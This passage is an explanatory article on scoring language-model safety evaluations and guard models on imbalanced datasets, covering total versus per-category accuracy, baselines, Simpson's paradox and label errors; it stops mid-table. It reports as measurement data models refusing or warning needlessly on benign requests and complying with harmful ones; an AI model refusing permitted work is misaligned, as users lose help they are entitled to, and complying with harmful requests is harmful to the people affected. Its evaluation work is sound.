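# Total and per-category accuracy on imbalanced safety datasets: why they disagree and how to report results for language models

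## Imbalanced safety data and the basic measures

A safety dataset for language models is a collection of labelled prompts, responses or conversations. Each item is usually labelled "harmful" or "benign", and often has a second label for the kind of harm. Developers and outside researchers use these datasets to test whether a model can recognise harmful material, or how it behaves when a user asks for it. A dataset is imbalanced when one group of items is far larger than the others. For example, it might contain nine benign prompts for every harmful one, or hundreds of prompts about hacking and only thirty about child safety.

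Imbalance matters because the most common score, correct answers divided by all items, gives each item the same weight. The score therefore depends mostly on the largest group, and a model can do badly on a small group with little effect on the total. Scoring by group helps, but there are several ways to do it, and they can rank the same two models in opposite orders. The groups people care about most are also often too small to measure well.

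"Group" here can mean either a class or a category. A class is one of the labels a classifier must choose between, such as harmful or benign. A category is a kind of item in the test set, such as self-harm or fraud.

### What evaluators score

Sometimes the language model under test is itself a classifier, which reads text and returns a label. A guard model labels prompts or responses as safe or unsafe, usually so that a product can block the unsafe ones. A detector checks for one particular problem, such as prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in text that a model will process. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) compared five such systems on the same data, including the guard models Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard and an injection detector from ProtectAI. Each system ran once on the prompt alone and once on the prompt with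 the response.

A judge is a classifier that grades another model's responses. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) use the word for anything that grades responses, including human annotators. They test a judge on a "golden set" of prompts and responses whose correct labels are already known.

The other kind of evaluation grades the model's own answers. The evaluator sends the model prompts from a list of harm categories, a judge decides whether each answer is acceptable, and the results are reported by category. Developers publish many such results in system cards, the documents that report a model's tests at release. In the December 2025 card for GPT-5.2, OpenAI gave scores for eleven categories. GPT-5.2 Instant scored 1.000 on personal data and on extremism, 0.802 on hate and 0.770 on harassment. Academic work follows the same procedure. *You Shouldn't Have Asked*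 (2026) collected about 200 judged responses per model across 14 harm categories and measured how often the models declined to comply. Pooled over models, the rate ranged from 47% for requests for specialised advice to about 95% for violent crimes.

These evaluations are connected, because grading thousands of answers takes a judge, and the judge makes classification errors of its own. The measures below apply to both, since a safe answer to a dangerous request counts as a catch, and a refusal or needless warning in response to a harmless request counts as a false alarm.

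### Why the data are lopsided

Harm is rare in ordinary use. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent, and that 0.01% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. At 0.05%, an annotator drawing messages at random would have to read about two million to find a thousand relevant ones.

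Broader definitions give higher figures. *ShareChat* (2025), a dataset of conversations shared by users of five chatbot platforms, found toxic user content in 6.8% to 9.7% of conversations, depending on the detector. "Toxic" there includes mere rudeness, and people choose which conversations to share, so these figures are a poor guide to traffic in general. *TWGuard* (2026), which presents a guard model for Taiwanese content, used real-world data of which 7.2% was unsafe. These estimates of prevalence, the share of items that belong to a class, differ by a factor of almost a thousand, mostly because they count different things. A report that gives a prevalence for "harm" should therefore state which harm was counted and who or what counted it.

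Examples of rare harms are also expensive to collect. As Collot and colleagues point out, nobody knows the true labels while building the set, and a good golden set needs responses from several models because models fail in different ways. Balancing the set afterwards has drawbacks too. Discarding benign items until the classes match wastes labels that someone has paid for, and duplicating harmful items makes the set unlike the material it came from, so most golden sets stay imbalanced.

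Many developers get around the rarity by building test sets from hard cases. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes benchmarks built around conversations that earlier models had handled badly, and warns that error rates on them do not represent average traffic. This is a sensible way to find faults, but it makes the total score depend on the mix of items the developers chose.

Many safety benchmarks contain only harmful requests, so a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score, while others consist mainly of harmless requests that look dangerous, so a model that answers everything scores well. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) shows how much the choice of benchmark can matter. It checked four models against their own stated safety policies and counted 14,072 violations. All of them came from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of unsafe requests, and none came from XSTest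 or OR-Bench, which researchers use mainly to test for excessive refusal.

The usual solution is to score harmful and benign requests separately, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused benign requests on sensitive topics, but gave undesirable answers to harmful single-turn requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. If the two results were combined, the good behaviour on benign requests would hide part of the bad behaviour on harmful ones.

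The discussion so far concerns imbalance between classes. A dataset can also be imbalanced between harm categories, and it can have either imbalance without the other. For example, a dataset of 500 harmful and 500 benign prompts has balanced classes even if 450 of the harmful prompts are about fraud. In *HarmProfile* (2026), the topics under "jailbreak" (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training) range from 31 samples on child safety and sexual content to 441 on cyber intrusion and malware. A score pooled over those samples would give the malware topic about fourteen times the weight of the child-safety topic, a ratio few people would choose deliberately.

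A model can perform badly in one category with little effect on its total score. *Section 8*, an online summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model responded harmlessly to 97.84% of harmful requests, compared with 99.27% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Nearly all of this 1.43-point gap came from one category, illegal and controlled substances, where Mythos Preview failed more than 25% of the time and Opus 4.6 less than 5%. Since a difference of more than 20 points in that category changed the total so little, the category can have carried at most about 7% of the weight.

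### The confusion matrix and the measures it yields

A confusion matrix is a table that compares the true labels with the classifier's answers. The counts below come from a worked example in *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026), with "positive" and "negative" changed to "harmful" and "benign".

| | Flagged as harmful | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 80 (true positives, TP) | 20 (false negatives, FN) | 100 |
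| Truly benign | 90 (false positives, FP) | 810 (true negatives, TN) | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

Total accuracy is the share of all items that the classifier gets right. Some evaluations call it the total-correct score.

Total accuracy = (TP + TN) / all items = (80 + 810) / 1,000 = 89%

Recall is the share of truly harmful items that the classifier flags. Its complement, here 20%, is the miss rate.

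Recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 80 / 100 = 80%

The false-alarm rate is the share of truly benign items that the classifier flags.

False-alarm rate = FP / (FP + TN) = 90 / 900 = 10%

Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly harmful.

Precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 80 / 170 = 47%

Per-category accuracy is the number of correct answers within one category or class divided by the number of items in it. For a class, this equals the class's recall, which is 80% for the harmful class in the table and 90% for the benign one. Accuracy on a harm category requires a separate count, because the table's four cells don't break down harmful items by category. For example, if ten of the hundred harmful items concern self-harm and the classifier flags four of them, its accuracy on self-harm is 40%.

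Recall uses only harmful items and the false-alarm rate uses only benign ones, so neither should change if someone adds another thousand benign items of the same kind. Precision falls, because it is the share of flagged items that are harmful, and more benign items bring more false alarms. OpenAI compares this to screening for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

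Total accuracy moves as well. Baygin and colleagues write it as an average of the two class rates, with prevalence as the weight:

Total accuracy = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − false-alarm rate)

For the table, total accuracy is 0.1 × 0.80 + 0.9 × 0.90 = 0.89. Benign items have nine tenths of the weight, so halving recall from 80% to 40% lowers total accuracy only from 89% to 85%.

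Recall means little without the false-alarm rate, and vice versa, because a detector can do well on one and badly on the other. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested two off-the-shelf prompt-injection detectors on a mix of attacks and benign prompts. ProtectAI's detector raised false alarms on only 4.2% of benign prompts, but it flagged just 8% of the indirect injections and none of the plainly harmful requests, though it was trained on injections rather than on requests of that kind. Deepset's detector caught 99.8% of attacks but also flagged 82.4% of the benign prompts.

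The same two rates can describe a model's own answers. *Before You Continue* (2026) examined whether 13 conversational models warn a user whose plans contain a time-related safety problem that the user has not asked about. The models gave the warning in 3,474 of 11,401 cases, a recall of 30.5%, and warned needlessly in 342 of 17,511 control cases, a false-alarm rate of just under 2%. Those counts give a precision of 91% and a total accuracy of 71%. The total accuracy alone does not show that the models missed more than two thirds of the safety problems. The best model, Claude Opus 5, caught 84.9%, but it also had the highest false-alarm rate, 6.98%, so part of its lead came from warning more readily.

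### The accuracy paradox and the majority baseline

If a test set has 99 benign items and one harmful item, a classifier that ignores the text and always answers "benign" has a total accuracy of 99%. Its recall on harmful items is zero, and its precision is undefined because it flags nothing, which makes the formula divide by zero. Statisticians call this the accuracy paradox, because a useless rule can have a higher total accuracy than a useful one on imbalanced data.

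Baygin and colleagues compare two classifiers on 10,000 cases, 100 of them positive. A rule that always answers "negative" has an accuracy of 99.0%, while a screening model that finds 80 of the 100 positives but raises 495 false alarms has an accuracy of 94.9%. Anyone choosing by accuracy alone would pick the rule, even though it finds no positives. The problem grows as harm gets rarer. On a random sample of messages with OpenAI's 0.05% prevalence, the same rule would have an accuracy of 99.95%.

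The majority baseline is the accuracy a classifier would get by always giving the most common label, which equals the share of the largest class. It shows how much of a total accuracy score is possible without telling the classes apart. The classifier in the confusion matrix above catches four in five harmful items, but its total accuracy is 89%, slightly below the majority baseline of 90% on that set.

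Real judges can also have a lower total accuracy than the majority baseline. Collot and colleagues compared two judges on a golden set of 1,000 items, 8.3% of them violations. One had an accuracy of 85% and a recall of 76%, and the other had an accuracy of 90% and a recall of 57%. The majority baseline was 91.7%. Total accuracy counts a missed violation and a false alarm equally, and this set had about eleven non-violating items for every violation. A judge can therefore be useful despite scoring below the baseline, and the second judge's higher total is not a good reason to prefer it.

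The baseline applies to graded answers too. On a benchmark that contains only harmful requests, the baseline is 100%, and a model can reach it by refusing everything. A score of 98% on such a benchmark doesn't measure how the model handles harmless requests.

Many researchers who work with imbalanced data have moved from accuracy to other measures. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* gives more weight to F1, which combines precision and recall, than to accuracy. Only 3.7% of its pairs were harmful, so always predicting the majority class would have given 96.3% accuracy. Collot and colleagues argue for balanced accuracy, the plain average of the recall of each class. F1 and balanced accuracy can disagree about which classifier is better, and neither shows how a model did on individual harm categories such as self-harm or fraud. Anyone who scores a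 language model on imbalanced safety data therefore still has to decide which numbers to report and what readers can conclude from each.

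## How the total can rise while a category gets worse

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to replace a guard model with a newer version and runs both on the same 2,000 prompts. A version is correct when it lets a benign prompt through or flags a harmful one. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Category | Items | Version 1 correct | Version 2 correct | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
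| Benign | 1,800 | 1,710 (95%) | 1,782 (99%) | +4 points |
| Fraud | 120 | 96 (80%) | 102 (85%) | +5 points |
| Self-harm | 60 | 48 (80%) | 30 (50%) | −30 points |
| Weapons | 20 | 14 (70%) | 8 (40%) | −30 points |
| Total | 2,000 | 1,868 (93.4%) | 1,922 (96.1%) | +2.7 points |

Version 2 has higher total accuracy, but it misses half of the self-harm prompts, while version 1 missed a fifth. The macro average, which counts the four categories equally, falls from 81.25% to 68.5%. Chance could explain part of the fall on weapons, which has only 20 prompts, but that wouldn't change the arithmetic below.

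### The total as a weighted sum

Take a category with n items, of which the model gets c right, in a test set of N items. The category adds c/N to total accuracy, and this can be split into two factors:

c/N = (n/N) × (c/n) = share of the test set × per-category accuracy

Adding up the categories gives the total:

Total accuracy = sum over categories of (share × per-category accuracy)

This works for any number of categories, as long as each item belongs to exactly one of them. The formula in the previous section, which weights the two class rates by prevalence, is the case with two categories. If two versions take the same test, the shares are the same for both, so only the accuracies can differ:

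Change in total = sum over categories of (share × change in per-category accuracy)

In the example the shares are 90%, 6%, 3% and 1%, so the change in the total is

0.90 × 4 + 0.06 × 5 − 0.03 × 30 − 0.01 × 30 = 3.6 + 0.3 − 0.9 − 0.3 = 2.7 points

Version 2 gets 78 more benign and fraud prompts right but 24 fewer self-harm and weapons prompts, for a net gain of 54. The benign prompts alone contribute a gain of more than 54.

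The total rises despite a loss in a small category when the gains in other categories, weighted by their shares of the prompts, add up to more than the loss weighted by its own share. There are 30 times as many benign prompts as self-harm prompts here, so a gain of one point on benign prompts cancels a loss of 30 points on self-harm. A category can't lower the total by more than its share. If version 2 had missed every self-harm prompt and every weapons prompt, its total would still have been 94.2%, which is higher than version 1's.

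### Hidden losses in real evaluations

In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) found a loss of this kind after training three small open models to show less gender bias. They tested the models before and after on BBQ, a benchmark of 58,492 multiple-choice questions about social bias across nine attributes, such as age, religion and physical appearance. Half of the questions are ambiguous, meaning the text doesn't give enough information to choose a person, so the right answer is "unknown" or something similar. Average accuracy rose by 14.5% for Mistral 7B, 7.6% for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.7% for Qwen 2.5 7B. Average accuracy on the ambiguous questions alone also rose, by about 3% to 4%, but accuracy on those about physical appearance fell in all three models, by more than chance could plausibly explain.

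A breakdown by attribute would not have revealed this. With both kinds of question pooled, accuracy on physical appearance went up in every model, because the gains on unambiguous questions outweighed the losses on ambiguous ones. Per-category accuracy is itself a total over the kinds of item in the category, so it can hide a loss in the same way. (Some of Mistral 7B's improvement was probably a matter of format, since before the training it often failed to answer with a single letter as instructed.)

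Giving every category the same weight makes a decline in one category easier to see, but less so when there are many categories. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) scored successive models on nine dimensions of conversational behaviour. GPT-5's score for "advice restraint" dropped by 2.44, while the aggregate over all nine dimensions dropped by only 0.32. A drop of 2.44 in one of nine scores lowers their plain mean by 0.27. The macro average in the running example falls sharply because two of only four categories got much worse. With forty categories, a 30-point fall in one would lower the macro average by less than a point.

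Gains and losses can also cancel, leaving the average unchanged. *GLiGuard* (2026) tested an extra rule for its guard model, under which the model flags a response if its harm-category classifier finds a harm, even when its main output is "safe". F1 rose by 2.1 points on the benchmark HarmBench and fell by 0.4 to 0.9 points on three others, and the average stayed at 82.7. The paper makes the rule the default for responses because the model already used the same kind of rule for prompts, and it notes that the gain on HarmBench did not lower the average. But one of the three losses was on XSTest, which tests for excessive refusal, so a company whose users often ask harmless questions that look dangerous might prefer to leave the rule off. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026), a protective training method lowered the overall failure rate of the guard model WildGuard from 9.2% to 3.6% but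 raised its failure rate on physical harm from 0% to 10%.

The total is also a weighted sum over single items, each with a weight of 1/N, so gains on some items can hide losses on others. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 900 benchmark questions, 50 times each. It counted a question as reliably better or worse only if a model's success rate changed by at least 20 points and the change was statistically significant. All nine comparisons, covering three pairs of models on three benchmarks, contained both reliable gains and reliable losses. In the six where the total rose, between 4.4% and 8.3% of the questions got reliably worse. The largest rise was 7.3 points, on hard mathematics problems, where 17% improved and 6% got worse. The questions tested knowledge, mathematics and instruction following rather than safety, but there is no obvious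 reason for safety to be different, so it would be unwise to assume that an upgrade with a higher total has made nothing worse.

### When the mix changes and the model does not

The total can also change while the model stays the same. Suppose the developer decides that 200 harmful prompts are too few and replaces 600 of the benign prompts with harmful ones. The new set has 1,200 benign prompts, 400 on fraud, 300 on self-harm and 100 on weapons. If the new prompts are as hard as the old ones, version 1 still gets 95%, 80%, 80% and 70% right in these four categories, but its total falls from 93.4% to 88.5% because the categories where it is less accurate now make up more of the set.

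Baygin and colleagues calculated the size of this effect for a classifier with the same error rates as the one in the previous section's confusion matrix. Its accuracy rises from 85% when half of the items are positive to 90% when one in a thousand is.

Developers change test sets between versions, often for good reasons. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI explains that it introduced its Production Benchmarks, which represent challenging examples from real use, because its earlier standard evaluations had become "relatively saturated". Once nearly every model scores close to 100%, a test isn't much use for comparing them. But a model can score lower on the harder set than its predecessor did on the easier one without being any less safe.

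When the model and the mix both change, there is a standard way of dividing the difference between them, the Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition. It takes its name from a demographer and two economists, and *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (2025) sets it out in general form. For test scores it becomes:

Difference in totals = sum of (new share × change in accuracy) + sum of (change in share × old accuracy)

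Suppose the developer has version 1's score on the old set (93.4%) and version 2's score on the new set (85.9%). The difference is −7.5 points, of which the change of model accounts for −2.6 (the first sum) and the change of mix for −4.9 (the second).

This split depends on which shares the first sum uses. If the first sum uses the old shares and the second uses the new accuracies, the change of model contributes +2.7 points and the change of mix −10.2. Both splits are correct, because version 2 is more accurate than version 1 on the old set and less accurate on the new one, where version 1 scores 88.5%. Anyone who calls one version better overall has to say which mix they care about.

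### Two models that change places

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) shows how large this effect can be in real models. It combines seven existing safety benchmarks, with about 200 items from each, and asks the model to flag or not flag each item. Hu balanced the items from each benchmark so that roughly half are harmful and a model could not score well by flagging everything.

Two of the models Hu tested make opposite mistakes. Llama-3.1-8B flags 85% of the benign items and misses 8% of the harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flags 10% and misses 54%. OLMo has the higher accuracy on the balanced items. The table adds two mixes that Hu did not test, with accuracies calculated by applying the weighted sum to Hu's error rates.

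| Mix | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 90% harmful (calculated) | 84.6% | 50.3% |
| About half harmful (measured by Hu) | 53.6% | 67.8% |
| 90% benign (calculated) | 22.9% | 85.8% |

Llama leads by 34 points on the mostly harmful set, and OLMo leads by 63 points on the mostly benign set. By the same calculation, their total accuracy is equal when about 62% of the items are harmful. Both models score below the 90% majority baseline on both imbalanced sets, so neither would be a good choice for either set.

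The ranking of dedicated guard models can also depend on the share of benign items. Hu tested four of these models on six of the benchmarks, excluding one on everyday morality because guard models are not built for it. ShieldGemma 9B raised false alarms on 3.8% of benign items and missed 50.2% of harmful ones, partly because its policy covers only four types of harm. WildGuard 7B raised false alarms on 13.1% and missed 10.9%. At those rates, WildGuard would be 88% accurate and ShieldGemma 73% on a set with equal numbers of harmful and benign items. On a set that is 90% benign, ShieldGemma would lead by 91.6% to 87.1%, while still missing half of the harmful items. WildGuard's training data overlapped with one of the benchmarks, which may have improved its results, but the gap in miss rates is very large, at 39.3 percentage points.

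These calculations assume that a model's error rates stay the same when the mix changes, which is safe only if the added items resemble the existing ones. In Hu's results, OLMo missed 94% of the harmful items from BeaverTails, a set of prompts and responses covering many kinds of harm, but only 16% of those from XSTest. Its overall miss rate of 54% therefore depends on Hu's decision to draw equally from the seven benchmarks.

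The rates also depend on the prompt. Hu had the models answer (A) to flag an item and (B) not to flag it, then swapped the letters in some of the tests. On the morality benchmark, the swap took OLMo from missing 80% of the harmful items to missing 2%, while its false-alarm rate rose from 3% to 73%. Llama still flagged too much after the swap, but much less than before. Rewording the instructions mattered less. In 11 of 12 cases, the model's more common type of error stayed the same. An error profile like those in the table therefore describes a model with a particular prompt, not the model alone.

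### Simpson's paradox

One model can lead in every category and still have the lower total if evaluators tested the two models on different mixes of prompts. Suppose a rival guard model gets 97% of benign prompts right, 85% of fraud, 85% of self-harm and 75% of weapons, beating version 1 in all four categories. If its developer tested it on the set with 1,200 benign prompts, its total is 91.7%. Version 1's published total is 93.4%, but it comes from the set with 1,800 benign prompts. A buyer who compared the two totals would choose the worse model. On version 1's test set, the rival would have scored 95.7%.

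This is an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds in every subgroup disappears or reverses in the combined data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson’s Paradox* (2021) gives the numbers from Edward Simpson's 1951 paper on a medical treatment. Half of the 40 treated patients recovered, and so did half of the 12 untreated ones, so the treatment appears to have no effect. But 8 of 13 treated men recovered, compared with 4 of 7 untreated men, and 12 of 27 treated women recovered, compared with 2 of 5 untreated women, so treated patients did better among both men and women. Men recovered more often than women but made up a smaller share of the treated patients than of the untreated ones, which lowered the overall recovery rate of the treated. In early Covid-19 data the relationship fully reversed, with a higher fatality rate in Italy than in China overall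 but a higher rate in China within every age group.

A model can lead in every category and still have the lower total, even when both test sets are the same size. *When Numbers Mislead Us* (2025) illustrates this paradox with two groups of 80 cases each, in which the group with the better rate in each subgroup has 32 successes in total and the other has 40. This reversal can't happen if each category makes up the same share of both test sets, because every term in the leading model's weighted sum is then larger, so its total must be larger too.

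Version 2 improved in two categories and got worse in two, so the total depends on how much weight each pair gets. This isn't Simpson's paradox, because both versions were tested on the same questions. The result that Paraschou and colleagues liken to the paradox is also closer to this ordinary trade-off, because each model was tested on the same benchmark before and after training and improved on some questions while getting worse on others.

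The paradox can still occur on a shared test set if the evaluator drops missing or unreadable answers. If one model often fails to answer the self-harm prompts, dropping them in effect makes self-harm a smaller share of that model's test. Xu and Wu avoid this by counting refusals and badly formatted answers as failures instead of dropping them.

### When the total is the right number

Opitz (2024) points out in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* that total accuracy estimates the chance that a model is right about an item drawn at random from the test set. If the test set is a random sample of what the model will see in use, total accuracy also estimates its chance of being right in use. In that case, total accuracy is the right metric, rather than a macro average, for estimating how often a guard model will make a mistake.

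The macro average also depends on a particular mix of categories. Opitz shows that balanced accuracy, under the name "macro recall", equals the accuracy a classifier would have if every class were the same size. Likewise, version 2's macro average of 68.5% is the total it would get on a set with equal numbers of benign, fraud, self-harm and weapons prompts, which no product's traffic has. There can still be good reasons to prefer the macro average, for instance that self-harm matters far more than its share of the traffic suggests, but those reasons depend on how much each category matters and have to be defended on that basis.

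Total accuracy also counts every error the same. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) shows that choosing the classifier with the highest accuracy is the same as choosing the one with the lowest expected loss when a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. If they are, version 2 is better, with 78 errors in 2,000 prompts against 132 for version 1.

Version 2 raises 72 fewer false alarms than version 1 but misses 18 more harmful prompts, so version 1 is better if a miss is more than four times as bad as a false alarm. Many people would say that missing a self-harm prompt is worse than that. But this threshold also depends on the share of prompts that are harmful. If only 1% of real prompts were harmful and both versions kept their error rates, version 1 would be better only if a miss were more than 44 times as bad as a false alarm. The case for version 2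 is therefore stronger than its self-harm score suggests, at least for a product where false alarms do real damage.

Hu made a similar comparison of the six general-purpose models in Safety-Flag. When 10% of items are harmful and misses and false alarms count equally, OLMo-2-7B has the lowest weighted error, even though it misses more than half of the harmful items. If a miss counts five times as much as a false alarm, Qwen2.5-32B has the lowest weighted error.

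*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* concludes that accuracy is meaningful only when both kinds of error are equally serious, prevalence is stable and people agree on the trade-offs, and that these conditions are rarely met in practice. A developer with access to real traffic can do more about prevalence than about the other two conditions. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI used prompts meant to represent real conversations and estimated that 99.9534% of the model's outputs would not violate its harassment policy. That is about one violation in 2,100 outputs, which is useful for knowing how often violations occur. It is of very little use for knowing what the model does when a user asks for help with harassing someone, because such requests are presumably a tiny share of the conversations.

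## Checking what the test set contains

Since the total depends on the mix of items, an evaluator should find out what the mix is before running any model. Five checks cover most of what can go wrong:

1. Count the items by class, category, source and language, including combinations such as harmful items in Swahili.
2. Compute the majority baseline.
3. List the categories with too few items to support a percentage.
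4. Look for any class or category whose items all come from one source.
5. Read a sample of the labels, especially in the rare class.

In the running example, 90% of the 2,000 prompts are benign, so the baseline is 90%, and version 1's total accuracy of 93.4% is only 3.4 points above it. The weapons category has 20 prompts, so each one changes the category's accuracy by five points, and "14 of 20" is a better way to report version 1's result than "70%".

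Near-copies should not count as separate items. *Intent Laundering* (2026) measured the similarity between prompts in AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, and found that over 45% are near-identical to others in the set. A model that refuses one request will probably refuse its near-copies, so sixty self-harm prompts that are near-copies of only twenty distinct requests provide little more information than those twenty alone.

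The number of languages in a dataset doesn't show how well it covers each one. In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) audited 20 datasets in Hausa, Swahili and French and found no native-language coverage of self-harm or sexual content in Hausa or Swahili. They also found publishers re-annotating old text and releasing it as a new dataset, so adding up dataset sizes may count the same text twice.

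The test set also needs both harmful and benign prompts in each language. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an early guard model design in which the developers translated only the harmful training prompts. The model learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of danger and flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today". A test set without benign Chinese prompts would have missed this fault.

### A benchmark of 14 guard models

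In *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) ran 14 open guard models on 79,331 items from four existing datasets. Most items come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of web text scored for toxicity by Perspective API, an automated service. The other three datasets supply only unsafe items. Qwen Guard, a model from Alibaba, had the highest overall recall.

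| Source | Safe items | Unsafe items | Share of all items | Qwen Guard's recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealToxicityPrompts | 35,938 | 31,583 | 85.1% | 80% |
| BeaverTails | 0 | 11,553 | 14.6% | 95% |
| StrongREJECT | 0 | 154 | 0.2% | 55% |
| HarmBench | 0 | 103 | 0.1% | 100% |
| Total | 35,938 | 43,393 | 100% | 84% |

The majority baseline is 54.7%, the accuracy of a guard that calls everything unsafe. Two of the 14 models score below it. Harsh and colleagues rank the models by recall because they consider a miss worse than a false alarm, but a guard that flagged everything would have a recall of 100% and rank first. Qwen Guard's lead comes partly from flagging too much, since its published scores imply that it flagged about 46% of the safe items.

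StrongREJECT is a set of forbidden requests, and Qwen Guard flagged only 84 of the 154 (54.5%). The next five models in the ranking flagged all 154. This failure barely affects the overall result, because flagging the other 70 would have raised Qwen Guard's recall by less than 0.2 points. If each of the four sources counted equally, Qwen Guard would drop from first place to sixth. Equal weights are hard to defend when one source has 103 unsafe items and another has 31,583, but a result this odd is a good reason to read the 70 outputs. Qwen Guard flagged every HarmBench request, so the cause could be a real weakness on these requests or just a formatting fault.

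The categories also differ in where their items come from. All 173 items on suicide and self-harm come from BeaverTails, while most of the items on threats come from RealToxicityPrompts. Averaged over the 14 models, recall was highest for self-harm, at 78%, and lowest for threats, at 43%. But all eleven guards built on large language models also did better on BeaverTails as a whole than on the unsafe items from RealToxicityPrompts. Some of the gap in recall between the two categories may therefore come from their sources, and these data aren't enough to separate the two effects.

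It also helps to check that the counts add up. The paper's eight category counts total 78,380, but its stated number of unsafe items is 43,393. The categories may include safe items too, but the table doesn't show how many unsafe items each category's recall is based on.

### When the definition of "unsafe" moves

Harsh and colleagues labelled an item from RealToxicityPrompts unsafe if its highest toxicity score was above 0.5. They then rescored the same items and model answers with other cutoffs, and F1 changed a lot.

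| Cutoff | Unsafe share | Qwen Guard recall | Qwen Guard precision | Qwen Guard F1 | Granite Guardian F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 90.6% | 71.2% | 96.5% | 0.819 | 0.692 |
| 0.5 | 54.7% | 84.0% | 68.8% | 0.756 | 0.726 |
| 0.7 | 24.4% | 92.3% | 33.8% | 0.494 | 0.553 |

Qwen Guard's recall and precision imply that it flags about 53,000 items at every cutoff. Only the labels change. Between the lowest cutoff and the highest, 52,480 items go from unsafe to safe, so any flags on them change from true positives to false positives. Among the five models with the highest recall, the F1 ranking reverses completely as the cutoff rises, with Qwen Guard falling from first to last and Granite Guardian rising from last to first. The paper describes the rankings as stable, which is true of the top models' recall.

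Imbalance explains only part of this result. If only the proportions had changed, with the same kinds of items in each category, recall and the false-alarm rate would have stayed the same. But Qwen Guard's recall rises by 21 points and its false-alarm rate rises from about 25% to 58%, because the items that move from one category to the other are the borderline ones.

We can roughly separate the two effects by holding each model's error rates at their values for the 0.5 cutoff. Lowering the unsafe share from 90.6% to 24.4% would then reduce Qwen Guard's F1 from 0.89 to 0.51 and Granite Guardian's from 0.80 to 0.56. The change in mix alone is therefore enough to produce a fall of about this size and put Granite Guardian ahead. The right cutoff depends on what the product is supposed to block, so it can't be determined from these scores.

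F1 scores from benchmarks with different unsafe shares are not comparable without calculating the F1 that a guard would get on each by flagging everything. At the 0.3 cutoff, such a guard would have an F1 of 0.95, well above Qwen Guard's 0.819. At the 0.7 cutoff, it would have 0.39, below Qwen Guard's 0.494.

A similar choice arises when a guard has more labels than the test set. Qwen Guard can answer "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial", and Harsh and colleagues counted "controversial" as unsafe. Counting it as safe would have cut the model's recall from 84% to 47% and put the model in tenth place. Evaluators should choose such rules before seeing the scores and publish the rules with the results.

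### When a class has its own source

Every safe item in the benchmark comes from RealToxicityPrompts, so the false-alarm rates measure how often the guards flag safe fragments of web text. They are weak evidence of how the guards would treat harmless questions to a chatbot. Precision on each of the other three sources is 100% for every model because those sources contain no safe items to flag by mistake.

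An item's source can also reveal its label. A rule that called everything from RealToxicityPrompts safe and everything else unsafe would be right on 60.2% of the items without reading any of them, a higher accuracy than four of the 14 guards achieved. Harsh and colleagues acknowledge the problem and also report results for RealToxicityPrompts alone, where both classes come from the same source. EthicalEye, a small toxicity classifier that ranks eighth overall, has the third-highest F1 on that subset.

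A feature nobody thought to check, such as image size, can give away the label. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (Barrios and Barrios, 2026) examined MSSBench, which tests whether a model notices that a photograph makes an ordinary request dangerous. In its chat portion, the safe photographs came from an existing image collection, while the unsafe ones came from the web and tended to be larger. A rule that labelled any image over 640 pixels on its longest side as unsafe was right 82.3% of the time. It beat four of seven commercial models, tied with two and lost only to Claude Opus 5.5.

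The models weren't necessarily using image size. When Barrios and Barrios padded every image to the same dimensions, the two open models that were best at telling safe scenes from unsafe ones did almost as well as before. But a score of 80% on this test is much less impressive when a rule that uses only image size gets 82%. The remedy was a smaller set of 88 matched pairs, on which the size rule falls to 50%.

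An evaluator can run the same kind of check on text by fitting a simple classifier to features that should be irrelevant, such as length, punctuation and source. If the classifier is much more accurate than the majority baseline, the classes differ in ways unrelated to harm.

### How label errors hurt the rare class

Faulty items are common in safety benchmarks. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) ran an automated auditor over 168 benchmarks and found major issues in 42.2% of the safety and alignment tasks, compared with 13.2% in mathematics. These issues include unclear tasks, bad grading rules, and wrong labels.

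Wrong labels do the most damage when one class is rare. Suppose a test set has 100,000 prompts, of which 1,000 are harmful, a prevalence of 1%. If annotators mislabel 1% of the 99,000 benign prompts, they add 990 prompts to the harmful class, which nearly doubles to 1,990. Mislabelling 1% of the harmful prompts would move only ten to the benign class.

The table shows how this affects a guard with version 1's overall error rates. The guard flags 79% of truly harmful prompts and 5% of truly benign ones, or 5,740 prompts in all.

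| | Correct labels | 990 errors at random | 990 errors, all on prompts the guard flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts labelled harmful | 1,000 | 1,990 | 1,990 |
| Of these, flagged | 790 | about 840 | 1,780 |
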